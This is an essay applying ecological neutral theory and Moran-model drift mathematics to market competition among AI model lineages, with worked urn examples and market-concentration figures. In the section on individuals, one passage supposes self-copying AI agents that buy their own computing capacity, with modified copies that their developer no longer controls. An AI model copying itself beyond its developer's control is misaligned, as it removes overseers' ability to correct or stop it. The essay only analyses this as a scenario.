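# Neutral community theory and drift among near-equivalent AI models

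## What neutral theory says and why it bears on AI models

Neutral theory is an ecological theory of how many species share a place and how common each one is. Ecologists usually explain these patterns by differences between species. For example, one species tolerates deep shade, while another grows quickly where a fallen tree lets in light. Neutral theory leaves these differences out and assumes that every organism has the same chances of reproducing and dying, whatever its species. Luck alone then makes some species common and removes others. Stephen Hubbell, an American ecologist who had spent two decades studying tropical trees, presented the best-known version of the theory in *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography* (2001).

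Several AI developers now sell general-purpose models that do much the same work for much the same customers. If those models became so alike that nobody had a lasting reason to prefer one, chance might determine which of them persist, as it does for the trees in Hubbell's model. How long that would take matters to anyone who hopes that power over advanced AI will stay divided.

### The puzzle on Barro Colorado

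Barro Colorado is a forested island in the Panama Canal. Between 1981 and 1983, botanists marked out a 1,000-by-500-metre plot there and tagged, measured and identified every free-standing woody stem at least a centimetre thick. *Thirty Years of Forest Census at Barro Colorado* (Condit, Chisholm and Hubbell, 2012) reports that this first count found 235,256 stems belonging to 296 species. All of these plants need light, water and much the same nutrients, and they stand within a few minutes' walk of one another, so it is not obvious why the most competitive species have not taken over.

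Competitive exclusion is the elimination of all but one competitor for the same limiting resource. Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He considered two populations that do not interbreed and that live in the same place and in the same way. If one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin argued that some difference in growth must always exist, because no two things in the real world are precisely equal. He called this the axiom of inequality. Even a small difference would compound until only one population remained. The naturalist Joseph Grinnell had already written in 1904 that two species with about the same food habits would not stay evenly balanced for long, and Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka worked out the mathematics in the 1920s and 1930s.

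Ecologists who accept the competitive exclusion principle explain a diverse forest by niches, the different ways in which species make a living. No observation can refute this explanation, because ecologists who see two similar species living side by side can conclude that they differ in some way nobody has noticed. Hardin conceded this, but defended the principle by comparing it to Newton's first law, which physicists also test only as part of a larger system. The ecologist LaMont Cole's reply in *Science*, *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), dismissed the principle as a "trite maxim" that might lead people to neglect important evidence. The principle also has a mathematical limit. In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) built a model in which any number of species can live on four resources, and pointed out that earlier proofs of exclusion had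 all assumed growth rates that depend linearly on the resources.

Niches explain part of what grows on Barro Colorado. Matthews and Whittaker (2014), in *Neutral theory and the species abundance distribution*, write that Hubbell found real ecological differences among the trees, but also that 75 per cent of the species (more than two hundred) occupied a similar shade-tolerant niche.

### Hubbell's answer

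Hubbell proposed that species alike in their chances of birth and death exclude one another very slowly, if at all. In a full forest, a seedling can grow up only where a tree has died, and every remaining tree is equally likely to be that seedling's parent. The number of trees in each species therefore rises and falls by chance, and a species disappears if its number reaches zero. Hubbell named this process ecological drift. Drift, for short, is change that comes from chance in individual births, deaths or choices, with no competitor favoured.

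How soon a species disappears depends mostly on how many individuals it has. A single death can remove a species that has only one tree. Condit and colleagues report that 10 of the 17 species with a single stem in the 1982 census had vanished from the plot by 2010. By contrast, Hubbell estimated that species with even modest abundance across their whole range would take millions to tens of millions of years to go extinct.

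Matthews and Whittaker explain that drift will eventually reduce a local community to a single species if it receives no immigrants. Hubbell's forest stays diverse because new species arise or seeds of absent species blow in from elsewhere. If these species arrive about as fast as others die out, the number of species holds steady while some species gradually replace others.

This part of the theory can be checked directly, because the botanists returned in 1985 and every five years afterwards. Over the six intervals up to 2010, Condit and colleagues recorded 22 appearances of species that had been absent at the previous count, among about 171,000 new stems (one for every 7,800 or so). They had separately calculated the rate a neutral forest would need to keep 291 species. The observed rate was within the calculated range in two intervals and just below it in one. In the other three it was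 higher, but by less than a factor of three. Disappearances outnumbered arrivals, 30 to 22, and the number of species fell from 296 to 288.

The agreement is good, and it shows that immigration is enough to account for the diversity of fifty hectares. It does not show that the trees are equivalent, and the same authors write of "evident non-neutrality" among them. It also does not explain why the surrounding region, where the immigrants come from, has so many species.

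Hubbell called the assumption of complete neutrality, under which trees are interchangeable, "patently false", but he made it anyway to see how much it could explain. Matthews and Whittaker distinguish a hard version of neutrality, in which species are functionally identical, from a weak one, in which a neutral model describes the community moderately well even though close study reveals differences between species. The weak version is more plausible for forests, and probably for any other system.

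Much of the disagreement between Hubbell and the defenders of niches is about what "coexistence" means. The ecologists Peter Chesson and Nancy Huntly argued in 1997 that niche differences are essential to coexistence at some scale of space or time. Hubbell replied that they are not essential if coexistence means living in the same place for geologically significant lengths of time. In his view, all species are transient, and theorists were wrong to require permanence. Both positions can be correct, because Chesson and Huntly were asking what would keep species together forever, while Hubbell was asking how long they would stay together without it.

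### Where the theory came from

Ecologists took the idea of neutrality from genetics. In the 1960s the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most changes in genetic molecules spread through populations by chance, because they neither help nor harm the organisms that carry them. Neutrality here means that each copy of a gene is equally likely to enter the next generation, whichever variant it is. Much of the mathematics still applies when species replace gene variants and individual organisms replace gene copies. *Neutral theory and community ecology* (Chave, 2004) traces these connections in detail.

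Hal Caswell made an early attempt at the transfer in his doctoral thesis, *A Neutral Model for Community Structure* (Caswell 1974), and published it two years later. In *Community Structure*, Caswell (1976) observed that existing approaches all gave interactions between species a major part in shaping communities. He wanted to know what a community would look like without them. In a 1979 paper on a tropical dry forest, before the first count on Barro Colorado began, Hubbell had also worked with the idea that plants of different species might be ecologically equivalent.

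Hubbell's 2001 book joined this notion to the theory of island biogeography, which Robert MacArthur and Edward O. Wilson developed in the 1960s to explain why islands hold fewer species than equal areas of mainland. Their theory treated all species as equal in their chances of reaching an island or dying out on it. Hubbell applied this equality to individuals instead. This allows a common species to be much less likely to die out than a rare one, even though no single tree has an advantage. It also lets the theory predict how common each species will be, as well as how many species there are. Bell (2001) described a closely related model in *Science*, in which individuals give birth and die at fixed rates and any surplus above the number the site can hold is removed at random.

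### Two equal rivals

Applying the argument to AI requires two terms, lineage and share. A lineage is one developer's succession of models, treated as a single competitor across all its versions. OpenAI's GPT models form one lineage and Anthropic's Claude models another. A lineage's share is its fraction of all use, spending or running copies. These measures can differ, so a figure for share is hard to interpret unless the measure is specified.

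Suppose two lineages, A and B, each hold half of 1,000 subscriptions. Subscriptions lapse at random, one at a time, and a new subscriber fills each vacancy by copying the choice of a randomly chosen existing subscriber. A renewal period is the time it takes for each subscription to be replaced once, on average. The figures that follow are calculated for illustration and do not describe any real market.

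If A and B are equally good, A's share drifts. It may be 53 per cent for a while and 46 per cent later, and nothing pulls it back towards half. After about 690 renewal periods on average, it reaches zero or 100 per cent and stays there, because a lineage without subscribers has nobody left for others to copy. A and B are equally likely to survive.

If A instead has a small, steady advantage, with each of its subscribers attracting 1 per cent more imitators than each of B's, A would typically hold 99 per cent of subscriptions after some 460 renewal periods. B would end up as the survivor in fewer than one case in a hundred. Hardin illustrated the same process with an imaginary savings bank that pays one of its two depositors 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01. Whenever their joint wealth reaches two million dollars, the bank confiscates half, in proportion to their holdings. The depositor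 with the better rate must eventually own everything. Hardin did not say how long this takes, but at these rates, accounts that start equal would need about 47,000 years to reach a ratio of 99 to 1. An advantage that decides the eventual outcome can therefore be too small to matter within a human lifetime.

Chance and advantage are also hard to tell apart by observation. Over the first few dozen renewal periods, random changes in how 1,000 subscriptions are divided are large enough to hide a 1 per cent advantage. Hardin describes a related difficulty in experiments by Thomas Park and his collaborators, who kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers in trials spanning more than a decade. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one. Hardin thought the result hard to interpret. It is consistent with exclusion being certain and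 chance partly determining which species survives, but undetected differences between the containers could also explain it.

The outcome changes if something protects whichever lineage is rarer. For example, large customers might insist on keeping a second supplier. If each percentage point that A holds above half reduces its growth relative to B by a tenth of a per cent per renewal period, A's 1 per cent advantage carries it to 60 per cent of subscriptions, where the reduction cancels the advantage, and B keeps the other 40. The shares still fluctuate by chance, and an unlikely run of losses could in theory eliminate B, but the expected time until that happens grows exponentially with the number of subscriptions. Of the mechanisms described here, only this one keeps both lineages indefinitely in a large market. A similar effect exists in the forest, where many species recruit less well among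 their own kind, although Condit and colleagues note that it has not been strong enough to save the rarest species on the plot.

Hubbell would count protection for rare species as neutral if every species got the same benefit at the same level of rarity. His own model includes no such benefit, and a stricter definition is clearer for AI. Under that definition, neutrality, or functional equivalence, means that every individual has the same chances of reproducing and dying, regardless of its lineage or how rare that lineage is.

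### The question for AI

Applying neutral theory to AI raises three questions. Are models of converging capability neutral, so that chance alone decides which of them gains a user or a running copy? If so, how fast would drift reduce their number? If one lineage is instead slightly better, how slowly would it displace the rest?

The answers affect what to expect from transient multipolarity, a period in which several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power but nothing keeps it that way permanently. Drift and slow displacement both allow such a period and end it. A period that outlasts every institution with a stake in it would be permanent for most purposes, while one that lasts a few years might be too short for anyone to rely on.

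No published work appears to have applied Hubbell's theory to competition among AI lineages. The nearest precedent is Hardin, who extended competitive exclusion to business and concluded that "the end of unrestricted competition is a monopoly". He thought that firms understood this and avoided it by forming cartels or selling slightly different products, and that societies avoided it with antimonopoly laws. He based this on the observation that competition among firms has the same structure as competition among species, and offered no data on firms.

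He also quoted an objection that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made in 1883. Bertrand considered two merchants selling identical goods and argued that whichever of them cut his price would at once attract all the business. AI models, unlike trees, have customers who can compare prices, and the more alike two products are, the more a small difference in price may matter. Convergence in capability could therefore make competition between AI lineages less neutral. The analogy between neutral theory and AI needs testing, especially its assumption of equivalence.

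## The neutral model step by step

To test whether AI models are equivalent, we first need to know what equivalence would produce. Neutral theory models this as a random process simple enough to act out with coloured balls. Geneticists call it the Moran model, after Patrick Moran, who devised it for variants of a gene. Blythe and McKane (2007) show in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* that the same process can describe trees of different species, or rival ways of saying the same thing in a language.

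We can picture the community as an urn that always holds J balls. Each ball is one individual, and its colour shows its lineage. In a forest, a ball is a tree; for AI, it might be a subscription or a running copy of a model. The numbers that follow are calculated from the neutral model and do not describe any real community.

### Ten balls in an urn

At every step, one randomly chosen ball leaves the urn and a new ball replaces it. With a small probability ν (nu), the new ball has a colour that has never appeared before. Otherwise it copies a ball chosen at random from those still in the urn. *Communication-free and Parallel Simulation of Neutral Biodiversity Models* (Langenstein, 2021) gives the whole rule as a computer program of fewer than twenty lines.

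Suppose that the urn holds five red balls, three blue and two green, and that ν is 0.1. A green ball leaves first. Five of the nine remaining balls are red, so the replacement is red with probability 0.9 × 5/9, or 0.5. If it is red, the urn now holds six red, three blue and one green. Next, a red ball leaves and a copy of a blue ball replaces it, which makes five red, four blue and one green. Then the last green ball leaves. Green cannot return, because no green ball remains to copy and a new colour is always one that has never appeared before. Another blue ball fills the gap, so there are now five red and five blue. At the fourth step, a red ball leaves and the replacement is a new colour, which happens with probability ν. The new ball is yellow and starts a lineage with one member.

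The yellow lineage has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing at the next step and a 9 per cent chance of gaining a second ball. The chance of gaining is lower because new colours fill a tenth of all vacancies. Every existing colour therefore shrinks slightly on average, by the same proportion whether it is common or rare. Without new colours, a colour would be as likely to gain a ball as to lose one.

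If ν is zero, gains and losses balance, so the expected number of balls of each colour never changes. Blythe and McKane use this to find each colour's chance of taking over. Without newcomers the urn must eventually hold a single colour, and the expected numbers can stay constant only if each colour's chance of taking over equals its starting share. Red would therefore take over half the time, blue three times in ten and green twice in ten.

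If ν is above zero, no colour can take over the urn permanently. New colours keep arriving and old ones keep disappearing, but the urn settles into a steady state in which the typical number of colours and the typical split of balls among them stay the same.

### Theta and the supply of newcomers

A single number, theta (θ), determines how diverse this steady state is. Hubbell called it the fundamental biodiversity number. For the urn described here, Langenstein gives it as

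θ = (J − 1)ν / (1 − ν),

which is very close to J × ν when the urn is large and new colours are rare. The ten-ball urn has a θ of exactly 1, since 9 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 1. So does an urn of 100 balls in which one replacement in a hundred is a new colour, and an urn of a million in which one in a million is.

J × ν is the average number of new lineages founded in one renewal period. A renewal period lasts J steps, because each step replaces one of J balls, and each step founds a new lineage with probability ν. The average is about one when θ is 1 and about two when θ is 2. The genetics literature may use different units, since Blythe and McKane note that writers on the Moran model often call a single step a "generation".

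Hubbell's own θ is 2 × J × ν, twice as large. The factor of two comes from the Wright–Fisher model, an older genetic model in which each generation is replaced all at once, so every individual lives equally long. In the urn, some balls stay for many steps and are copied many times, while others are removed before they are copied at all. This random variation in lifespan doubles the drift per renewal period, so the same ν supports less diversity. Langenstein reports that the Wright–Fisher model has about twice as many species as the Moran model.

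The same factor explains other definitions that look inconsistent. *Estimating the Strength of Selective Sweeps from Deep Population Diversity Data* (2012) defines θ as twice the product of population size and mutation rate, for organisms with one copy of each gene. Crane (2016), in *The Ubiquitous Ewens Sampling Formula*, uses four times that product because his organisms carry two copies. A published θ of 50 in Hubbell's convention corresponds to about 25 here.

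### How many lineages to expect

Suppose that somebody empties a settled urn one ball at a time and writes down each new colour. The first ball always adds one to the list. After i balls, the chance that the next one has a colour not yet on the list is θ/(θ + i). Warren Ewens, a mathematical geneticist, found this rule in 1972. The expected number of lineages in the urn is the sum of these chances:

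θ/θ + θ/(θ + 1) + θ/(θ + 2) + … + θ/(θ + J − 1).

For 100 balls and a θ of 1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100, or about 5.2 lineages. For a θ of 2, it is about 8.4. Doubling the supply of newcomers less than doubles the number of lineages because they all compete for the same hundred places.

Most of the colours appear early. With a θ of 1, the first ten balls include 2.9 colours on average, and the next ninety add only 2.3. With the same θ, an urn of 1,000 balls would hold about 7.5 colours and an urn of a million about 14.4. Crane explains that the number of colours grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of balls.

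This slow growth assumes that θ stays fixed, which means that a smaller share of replacements introduce a new colour as the urn gets bigger. If instead one replacement in a hundred founds a lineage at every urn size, going from 100 balls to 1,000 raises θ from 1 to about 10 and the expected number of lineages from 5 to about 47. A larger community therefore supports many more lineages only if the number of founders grows with it.

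Samples miss many lineages. Ewens estimated the number missing from a sample as θ times the logarithm of the population size divided by the sample size. If the population is a million, θ is 1 and the sample contains 1,000 individuals, about seven of the fourteen lineages will be missing. Nearly all of these will be very small, so a survey can estimate the largest shares well and still badly undercount the competitors.

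### How chance divides the urn

Ewens's best-known result goes further and gives the probability of every possible division of a sample. Let n be the size of the sample, m₁ the number of lineages that appear in it once, m₂ the number that appear twice, and so on. The probability of that particular set of counts is

n! / (θ(θ + 1)…(θ + n − 1)) × the product, for every j from 1 to n, of θ^(mⱼ) / (j^(mⱼ) × mⱼ!).

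The formula weights each division by the number of ways it can arise, and every additional lineage multiplies the weight by θ. A high θ therefore makes divisions into many lineages more likely. The exclamation marks stand for factorials, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

For example, in a sample of three balls, all three can have different colours, two can match while the third differs, or all three can match. With a θ of 1, the probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, in that order. With a θ of 2, they are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Hirose and Mano (2021) point out in *Asymptotic Moments Matching to Uniformly Minimum Variance Unbiased Estimation* that the formula applies to a whole population as well as to a sample from it, so setting n equal to J gives the probabilities for the full urn.

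These probabilities strongly favour unequal divisions. *Estimating the Strength of Selective Sweeps* contains a formula for the expected number of lineages with exactly k members, and it reduces to 1/k when θ is 1. On average, an urn of 100 balls contains one lineage with a single ball, half a lineage with two balls, a third of a lineage with three, and so on. More than half of the 5.2 expected lineages have fewer than ten balls. The largest lineage has 63 on average, the second 21 and the third 9. At a random moment, there is a 69 per cent chance that one lineage holds more than half the balls.

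The leading lineage in such an urn is no better than the others, though an observer would probably look for something it did better. Its balls happened to leave more copies, and a lineage with many balls is hard to displace by chance. Equal competitors should therefore produce a few common lineages and many rare ones rather than an even split.

*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes another urn, devised by Hoppe, that starts with only a black ball of weight θ. Each time a ball is drawn, it goes back with an additional ball of weight one. The added ball is a new colour if the drawn ball was black, and otherwise it matches the drawn ball. This urn only grows, but once it holds n coloured balls, their distribution among colours follows Ewens's formula.

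*Partition structures, Polya urns, the Ewens sampling formula* links the order in which colours enter Hoppe's urn to the ages of lineages in a neutral population. It follows that, in a large population, a lineage's chance of being the oldest equals its present share, so a lineage with 63 per cent of the places has a 63 per cent chance of being the oldest. Finding that the market leader entered early would therefore be weak evidence that early entry gives any lasting advantage in attracting customers.

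### Two random individuals and the effective number

The chance that two randomly chosen balls have the same colour is 1/(1 + θ), and tracing their histories backwards shows why. The search starts at the most recent step that added either ball to the urn. If that ball was a new colour, the two don't match, and if it was a copy of the other, they do. If it was a copy of some third ball, the search continues with the third ball's history in its place. At each step of the search, the chance of a new colour is ν and the chance of a copy of the other ball is (1 − ν)/(J − 1). These chances are in the ratio θ to 1, so the search ends in a match with probability 1/(1 + θ). Langenstein's simulations use the same backward search, so the computer doesn't have to follow lineages that left no descendants.

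*Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) extends the calculation from two individuals to any number. When θ is 1, the chance that all the balls in an urn are the same colour is one divided by the number of balls. The ten-ball urn would spend a tenth of its time in that state, and a 100-ball urn would spend a hundredth.

The matching chance leads to a better measure of diversity than a plain count, which gives a lineage with one ball as much weight as a lineage with 63. The effective number of lineages is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Five lineages with 20 balls each have an effective number of five, while five lineages with 63, 21, 9, 4 and 3 balls have one of only 2.2. The sum of squared shares is also the chance that two draws match if the first ball goes back before the second draw. Azaele, Suweis and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Mechanics of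 Ecological Systems*, list the closely related Simpson index among the measures ecologists use when abundance matters.

In a large neutral urn the squared shares add up to 1/(1 + θ) on average, so the corresponding effective number is 1 + θ. (Averaging the effective numbers of many separate urns would give a slightly higher figure, because the reciprocal of an average is smaller than the average of the reciprocals.) The values for an urn of 100 balls are:

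| θ | Expected number of lineages | Chance that two balls match | Effective number of lineages | Chance that one lineage holds a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 67% | 1.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 5.2 | 50% | 2.0 | 69% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 33% | 2.9 | 39% |
| 5 | 15.7 | 17% | 5.7 | 6% |

With a θ of 1, enlarging the urn to a million balls almost triples the expected number of lineages shown in the table, but the effective number stays at two because almost all of the extra lineages are tiny. The effective number is more informative for anyone concerned with how widely power is spread.

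### A small community fed by a larger one

Hubbell's full model has two levels. A small local community, such as the plot on Barro Colorado, receives immigrants from a much larger pool, which he called the metacommunity. The pool is an urn of the kind already described, with its own θ. When a ball leaves the local urn, a copy of a ball from the pool replaces it with probability m, and otherwise a copy of a local ball does. Langenstein explains that the model ignores new lineages that arise in the local community, because immigration brings in so many more, and that it treats the pool as unchanging.

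Immigration plays the same role in the local urn as new colours do in the pool. The local counterpart of θ is γ = (J − 1)m/(1 − m), which is roughly the number of immigrants per renewal period. Two local balls trace back to the same immigrant with probability 1/(1 + γ). If they trace back to different immigrants, they can still match, because the two immigrants may belong to the same lineage in the pool.

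Suppose the pool has a θ of 5 and the local urn holds 100 balls. If m is 1, every replacement comes from the pool, so the local urn is a random sample of the pool, with about 16 lineages and an effective number of 5.7. If one replacement in ten comes from the pool, the local urn has about 9.5 lineages and an effective number of 4.1. With one in a hundred, it has 3.7 lineages and an effective number of 1.7, and with one in a thousand, 1.4 and 1.1.

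As m approaches zero, immigrants become so rare that drift usually eliminates all but one lineage before the next successful arrival. The local community then has a single lineage nearly all the time, though an immigrant's descendants occasionally replace it. If m is exactly zero, the last lineage stays forever. The pool remains as diverse as before, because many small communities can each have a different single lineage. Blythe and McKane describe the same effect in genetics, where isolated populations lose different variants by chance, while migration makes their average composition converge. A count of lineages is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it covers one community or the whole pool.

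### What the model assumes

All these results depend on a fixed total. Under this condition, which ecologists call the zero-sum rule, every vacancy is filled and no places are added, so one lineage can gain a ball only when another loses one. The outcome is different if the total grows. In Hoppe's urn, balls only accumulate, so each addition changes the shares less than the one before. The shares eventually settle, and the effects of chance in the early draws become permanent.

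The model also assumes that each ball is replaced independently of the others. If bundles of ten balls always changed colour together, an urn of 100 would drift like an urn of ten. The number of balls in the formulas therefore represents the number of separate decisions, which can be much smaller than the number of individuals.

The neutral model also assumes identical chances. Azaele and colleagues distinguish neutral models from a wider family of symmetric ones, in which swapping the names of two species doesn't change the outcome. A model with protection for whichever species is rare is symmetric, but it isn't neutral under the stricter definition. For language, Blythe and McKane add that speakers must attach no prestige to either of two equivalent expressions. Equal function is therefore not enough if the people choosing have other reasons to prefer one option.

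Mathematicians have relaxed this assumption. *Generalization of the Ewens sampling formula to arbitrary fitness landscapes* (2016) gives variants different rates of success, and its formula reduces to Ewens's when all the rates are equal. *A refinement of the Ewens sampling formula* (2024) sorts variants into classes, each with its own θ, so new variants can appear more often in some classes than in others. Neutrality is therefore a special case in a larger family of models, and a poor fit to Ewens's formula need not mean abandoning the whole approach.

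Finally, newcomers start with one individual, and most die out as a result. If we ignore the slight losses to later arrivals, a lineage with one ball has a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten balls and a one in fifty chance of reaching fifty. Langenstein notes that this fills the model with very young, very small species. The ecologist James Rosindell and colleagues addressed this by counting a new species only after it has survived a set number of generations. If that number is nine, new species are counted at a tenth of the original rate.

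The repair changes which newcomers count, but each still starts with a single ball. In an urn of 100 balls, a lineage that entered with ten would have about a one in five chance of reaching fifty, ten times the chance of a lineage that entered with one.

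## Individuals, births and deaths among AI models

Ecologists have little trouble deciding what to count in a forest, because a tree is one individual, dies once, and produces seeds that grow into trees of the same species. AI models have no such obvious unit. One set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, can serve millions of people at once, and its developer can replace it everywhere at the same time. Researchers must define what counts as an individual before the neutral model can produce any figures for AI.

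A ball in the urn could represent a customer who chooses a model, a unit of computing capacity that runs one, or an AI agent that copies itself. No published source appears to define what the balls represent for AI, so these interpretations are new and open to dispute.

| | Customer or contract | Computing capacity | Self-copying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One account or contract | One server | One running copy |
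| Birth | A customer picks the lineage | An operator loads one of the lineage's models | A running copy starts another |
| Death | The customer leaves | The operator removes the model | The copy stops for good |
| Newcomer | A new developer's first customer | The first server to run a new developer's model | The first copy of a new developer's agent |
| Fixed total | All customers in the market | All servers available for running models | All capacity open to such agents |

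Under each reading, an upgrade from one version to the next by the same developer changes nothing, because a lineage includes all its versions.

### Customers and contracts

In the urn, a copy of a randomly chosen ball fills each vacancy, so a new customer would have to imitate a random existing one. People do something like this when they follow a recommendation. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025 and asked them to rate their reasons for adopting each one on a five-point scale. Word of mouth was the strongest reason among users of the Chinese assistant DeepSeek, at 4.02. Claude's users rated suitability for work (3.84) and answer quality (3.80) slightly above word of mouth (3.71). These customers judge the product as well as copying one another, and the process is neutral only if their judgments favour no lineage.

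Of the neutral model's assumptions, a fixed total number of individuals fits AI models worst. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, 1,300 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which draws on the prospectus for the company's public share sale. Much of the growth came from customers Anthropic already had, and the neutral model has no step in which an individual grows. Sacra, a research firm that tracks private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, which means that the previous year's customers were spending roughly nine times as much.

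When total use grows, a model can lose share without losing customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives an example from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to models from many companies. Closed models, which customers can reach only through a provider's service, handled about 80 per cent of the text there between May and September 2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories handled only 23 per cent. The second group is narrower than the first, but its absolute use was still rising while its share was low. Counting every lost percentage point as a departing customer would therefore badly overestimate the number of deaths.

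### Computing capacity

The number of servers is closer to fixed, at least over a few months, because new data centres take time to build. Processing time that a server spends on one lineage's model is not available to another's. Over several years, the number of servers grows too.

It is harder to say when a server passes from one lineage to another. An operator can replace the model on a server without replacing any hardware, but a developer may have paid for the server years in advance. Alba, Torrence and Day report in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (2026) that Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the company's long-term commitments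 already covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated capacity early in 2026. A lineage with such contracts could lose customers for years and still keep its servers.

Many of those servers do not run models for customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. A lineage's share of all servers may therefore differ greatly from its share of running copies.

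### Agents that copy themselves

A market of self-copying agents is hypothetical, but such an agent resembles a tree more closely than a customer or a server does, because its copies have parents and a successful copy leaves more descendants. Suppose that agents earn money by doing work and spend it on computing capacity, and that a copy stops when it can't pay. Once agents fill all the capacity they can obtain, a new copy can start only where another has stopped.

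The analogy is weakest in treating deaths as independent. Trees of one species differ in their genes and surroundings, whereas copies of one agent share the same weights and probably the same faults. One security flaw or change in what clients want could stop thousands of them at once. Agents might also change themselves, and someone would then have to decide when a modified copy had become a new lineage. Defining a lineage as one developer's succession of models would no longer settle that question if the developer had lost control of the copies.

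People can also end many "lives" at once under the other readings. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* quotes Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, on a summer 2026 order to Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models. Karstens says Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. A developer can also prevent births by withholding a release. No tree species has an owner who can do either, and the neutral model leaves such events out because it treats births and deaths as independent.

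The customer reading has the most data behind it, and the calculations that follow use it.

### Drift inside a single lineage

Gilestro (2026), a biologist at Imperial College London, applies the mathematics of drift to AI in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, but with a different kind of individual. He studies what happens when developers train each new model on the output of the previous one. He represents a model's knowledge as a list of items, such as facts or abilities, each with a frequency. To produce a child, he draws n samples from the parent's output and gives the child the frequencies found in those samples, so any item missing from them disappears.

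This procedure is exactly the Wright–Fisher model. Gilestro measures diversity as the chance that two randomly drawn items differ. On average, each generation multiplies this diversity by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of samples used to train each child. With 200 samples, a lineage would lose half its diversity in about 138 generations.

Adding real data has the same effect as immigration. If m real samples join each generation and remain a small minority, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95 per cent, however much model output accompanies them. The formula matches the one for Hubbell's local community, except for a factor of two between the Wright–Fisher and Moran models. Keeping rare items takes far more real data than keeping average diversity. An item that makes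 up one in ten thousand real samples has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing at all in a set of ten thousand.

Trained networks follow this arithmetic only roughly. Gilestro's text-like sequence generators gave some probability to items they had never seen and lost diversity more slowly than the model predicts. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster than predicted, falling from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations. It kept all thirty when real data made up about a tenth of its training samples.

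The individuals in this work are training samples, and the colours are items of knowledge. The drift is in the knowledge inside one lineage, as Gilestro makes clear by calling it a model of a learner. The market shares of rival lineages can change independently of that knowledge. Two developers' models could both forget the same rare language while each kept half the customers, or one could lose every customer with its knowledge intact. The two kinds of drift are still connected, because Gilestro shows that a lineage can recover a lost item from another lineage that still has it. A market with fewer lineages would therefore have fewer places to recover it from.

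### The effective number of choosers

Counting customers can greatly overstate the number of separate decisions. A company that picks one assistant for 10,000 employees adds 10,000 to the count with one decision.

The effective number of choosers, Jₑ, corrects for this. It is the number of independent, equally weighted choices that would produce as much drift as the real ones. Suppose that lineage A holds a share p of all use, and that each chooser independently picks A with probability p. If chooser i controls a fraction wᵢ of all use, the variance of A's new share is p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights. With N equal choosers, the variance would be p(1 − p)/N. The two are equal when

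Jₑ = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …).

This is the formula for the effective number of lineages, with customers' weights in place of lineages' shares. It follows from the neutral model, not from a study of AI.

In a hypothetical market of a million people who all use AI the same amount, two software platforms each choose a model for 100,000 users, and ten large firms each choose one for 20,000 employees. The remaining 600,000 people choose for themselves.

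| Choosers | Weight of each | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 platforms | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 10 firms | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 600,000 individuals | 0.000001 | 0.0000006 |
| All | | 0.0240006 |

One divided by the total is about 42, so the market drifts as if only 42 people were choosing, even though most users make their own choice. The 600,000 individuals add almost nothing to the drift because their random choices cancel out, while a platform's choice moves a tenth of the market in one step. If two equal lineages each start with half the market, a single round of choices would typically change their shares by about 8 percentage points. If a million users chose independently, the typical change would be about a twentieth of a point.

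The effective number of choosers falls further when many of them follow the same review or the same consultant, so that their choices go the same way in the same round. This effect is separate from the copying already assumed in the urn, where each newcomer copies an existing customer. If the choices of every pair of choosers have a correlation ρ, the sum of squared weights, S, increases to S + ρ(1 − S). A correlation of 0.01 lowers the 42 choosers to about 30. It would reduce a million equal individuals to about 100, even though two people choosing between equal lineages would agree 50.5 per cent of the time instead of 50.

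Large purchases of this kind do occur. Costa (2026), in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, lists the consulting firm Deloitte, which is providing Claude to 470,000 employees, and the bank JPMorgan, whose internal AI portal serves more than 200,000. JPMorgan built the portal so that it could switch between outside suppliers, so a few managers could redirect all that use. But a central purchase can also leave the choice of model to smaller units. In August 2025, the United States government arranged access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within fifteen days and left each agency free to adopt any or all of them.

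Anthropic's prospectus gives actual weights for some customers, measured by share of revenue. ITPro reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Those two alone limit the effective number of choosers among its customers to 35, however many others there were. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers together supplied about 25 per cent, and none supplied more than 10 per cent. The limit is then 80, reached only if the five had equal shares and every other customer's share was tiny. According to Sacra, Anthropic had about 40 million smaller customers, who together supplied 26 per cent of its revenue over the preceding twelve months.

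These limits apply to one lineage's customers and would be higher for the whole market. If Anthropic received 40 per cent of all spending and its rivals had no large customers, the two customers of 2025 would limit the market to about 217 effective choosers. The limit would stay at 35 only if the same two customers each supplied 12 per cent of the rivals' revenue.

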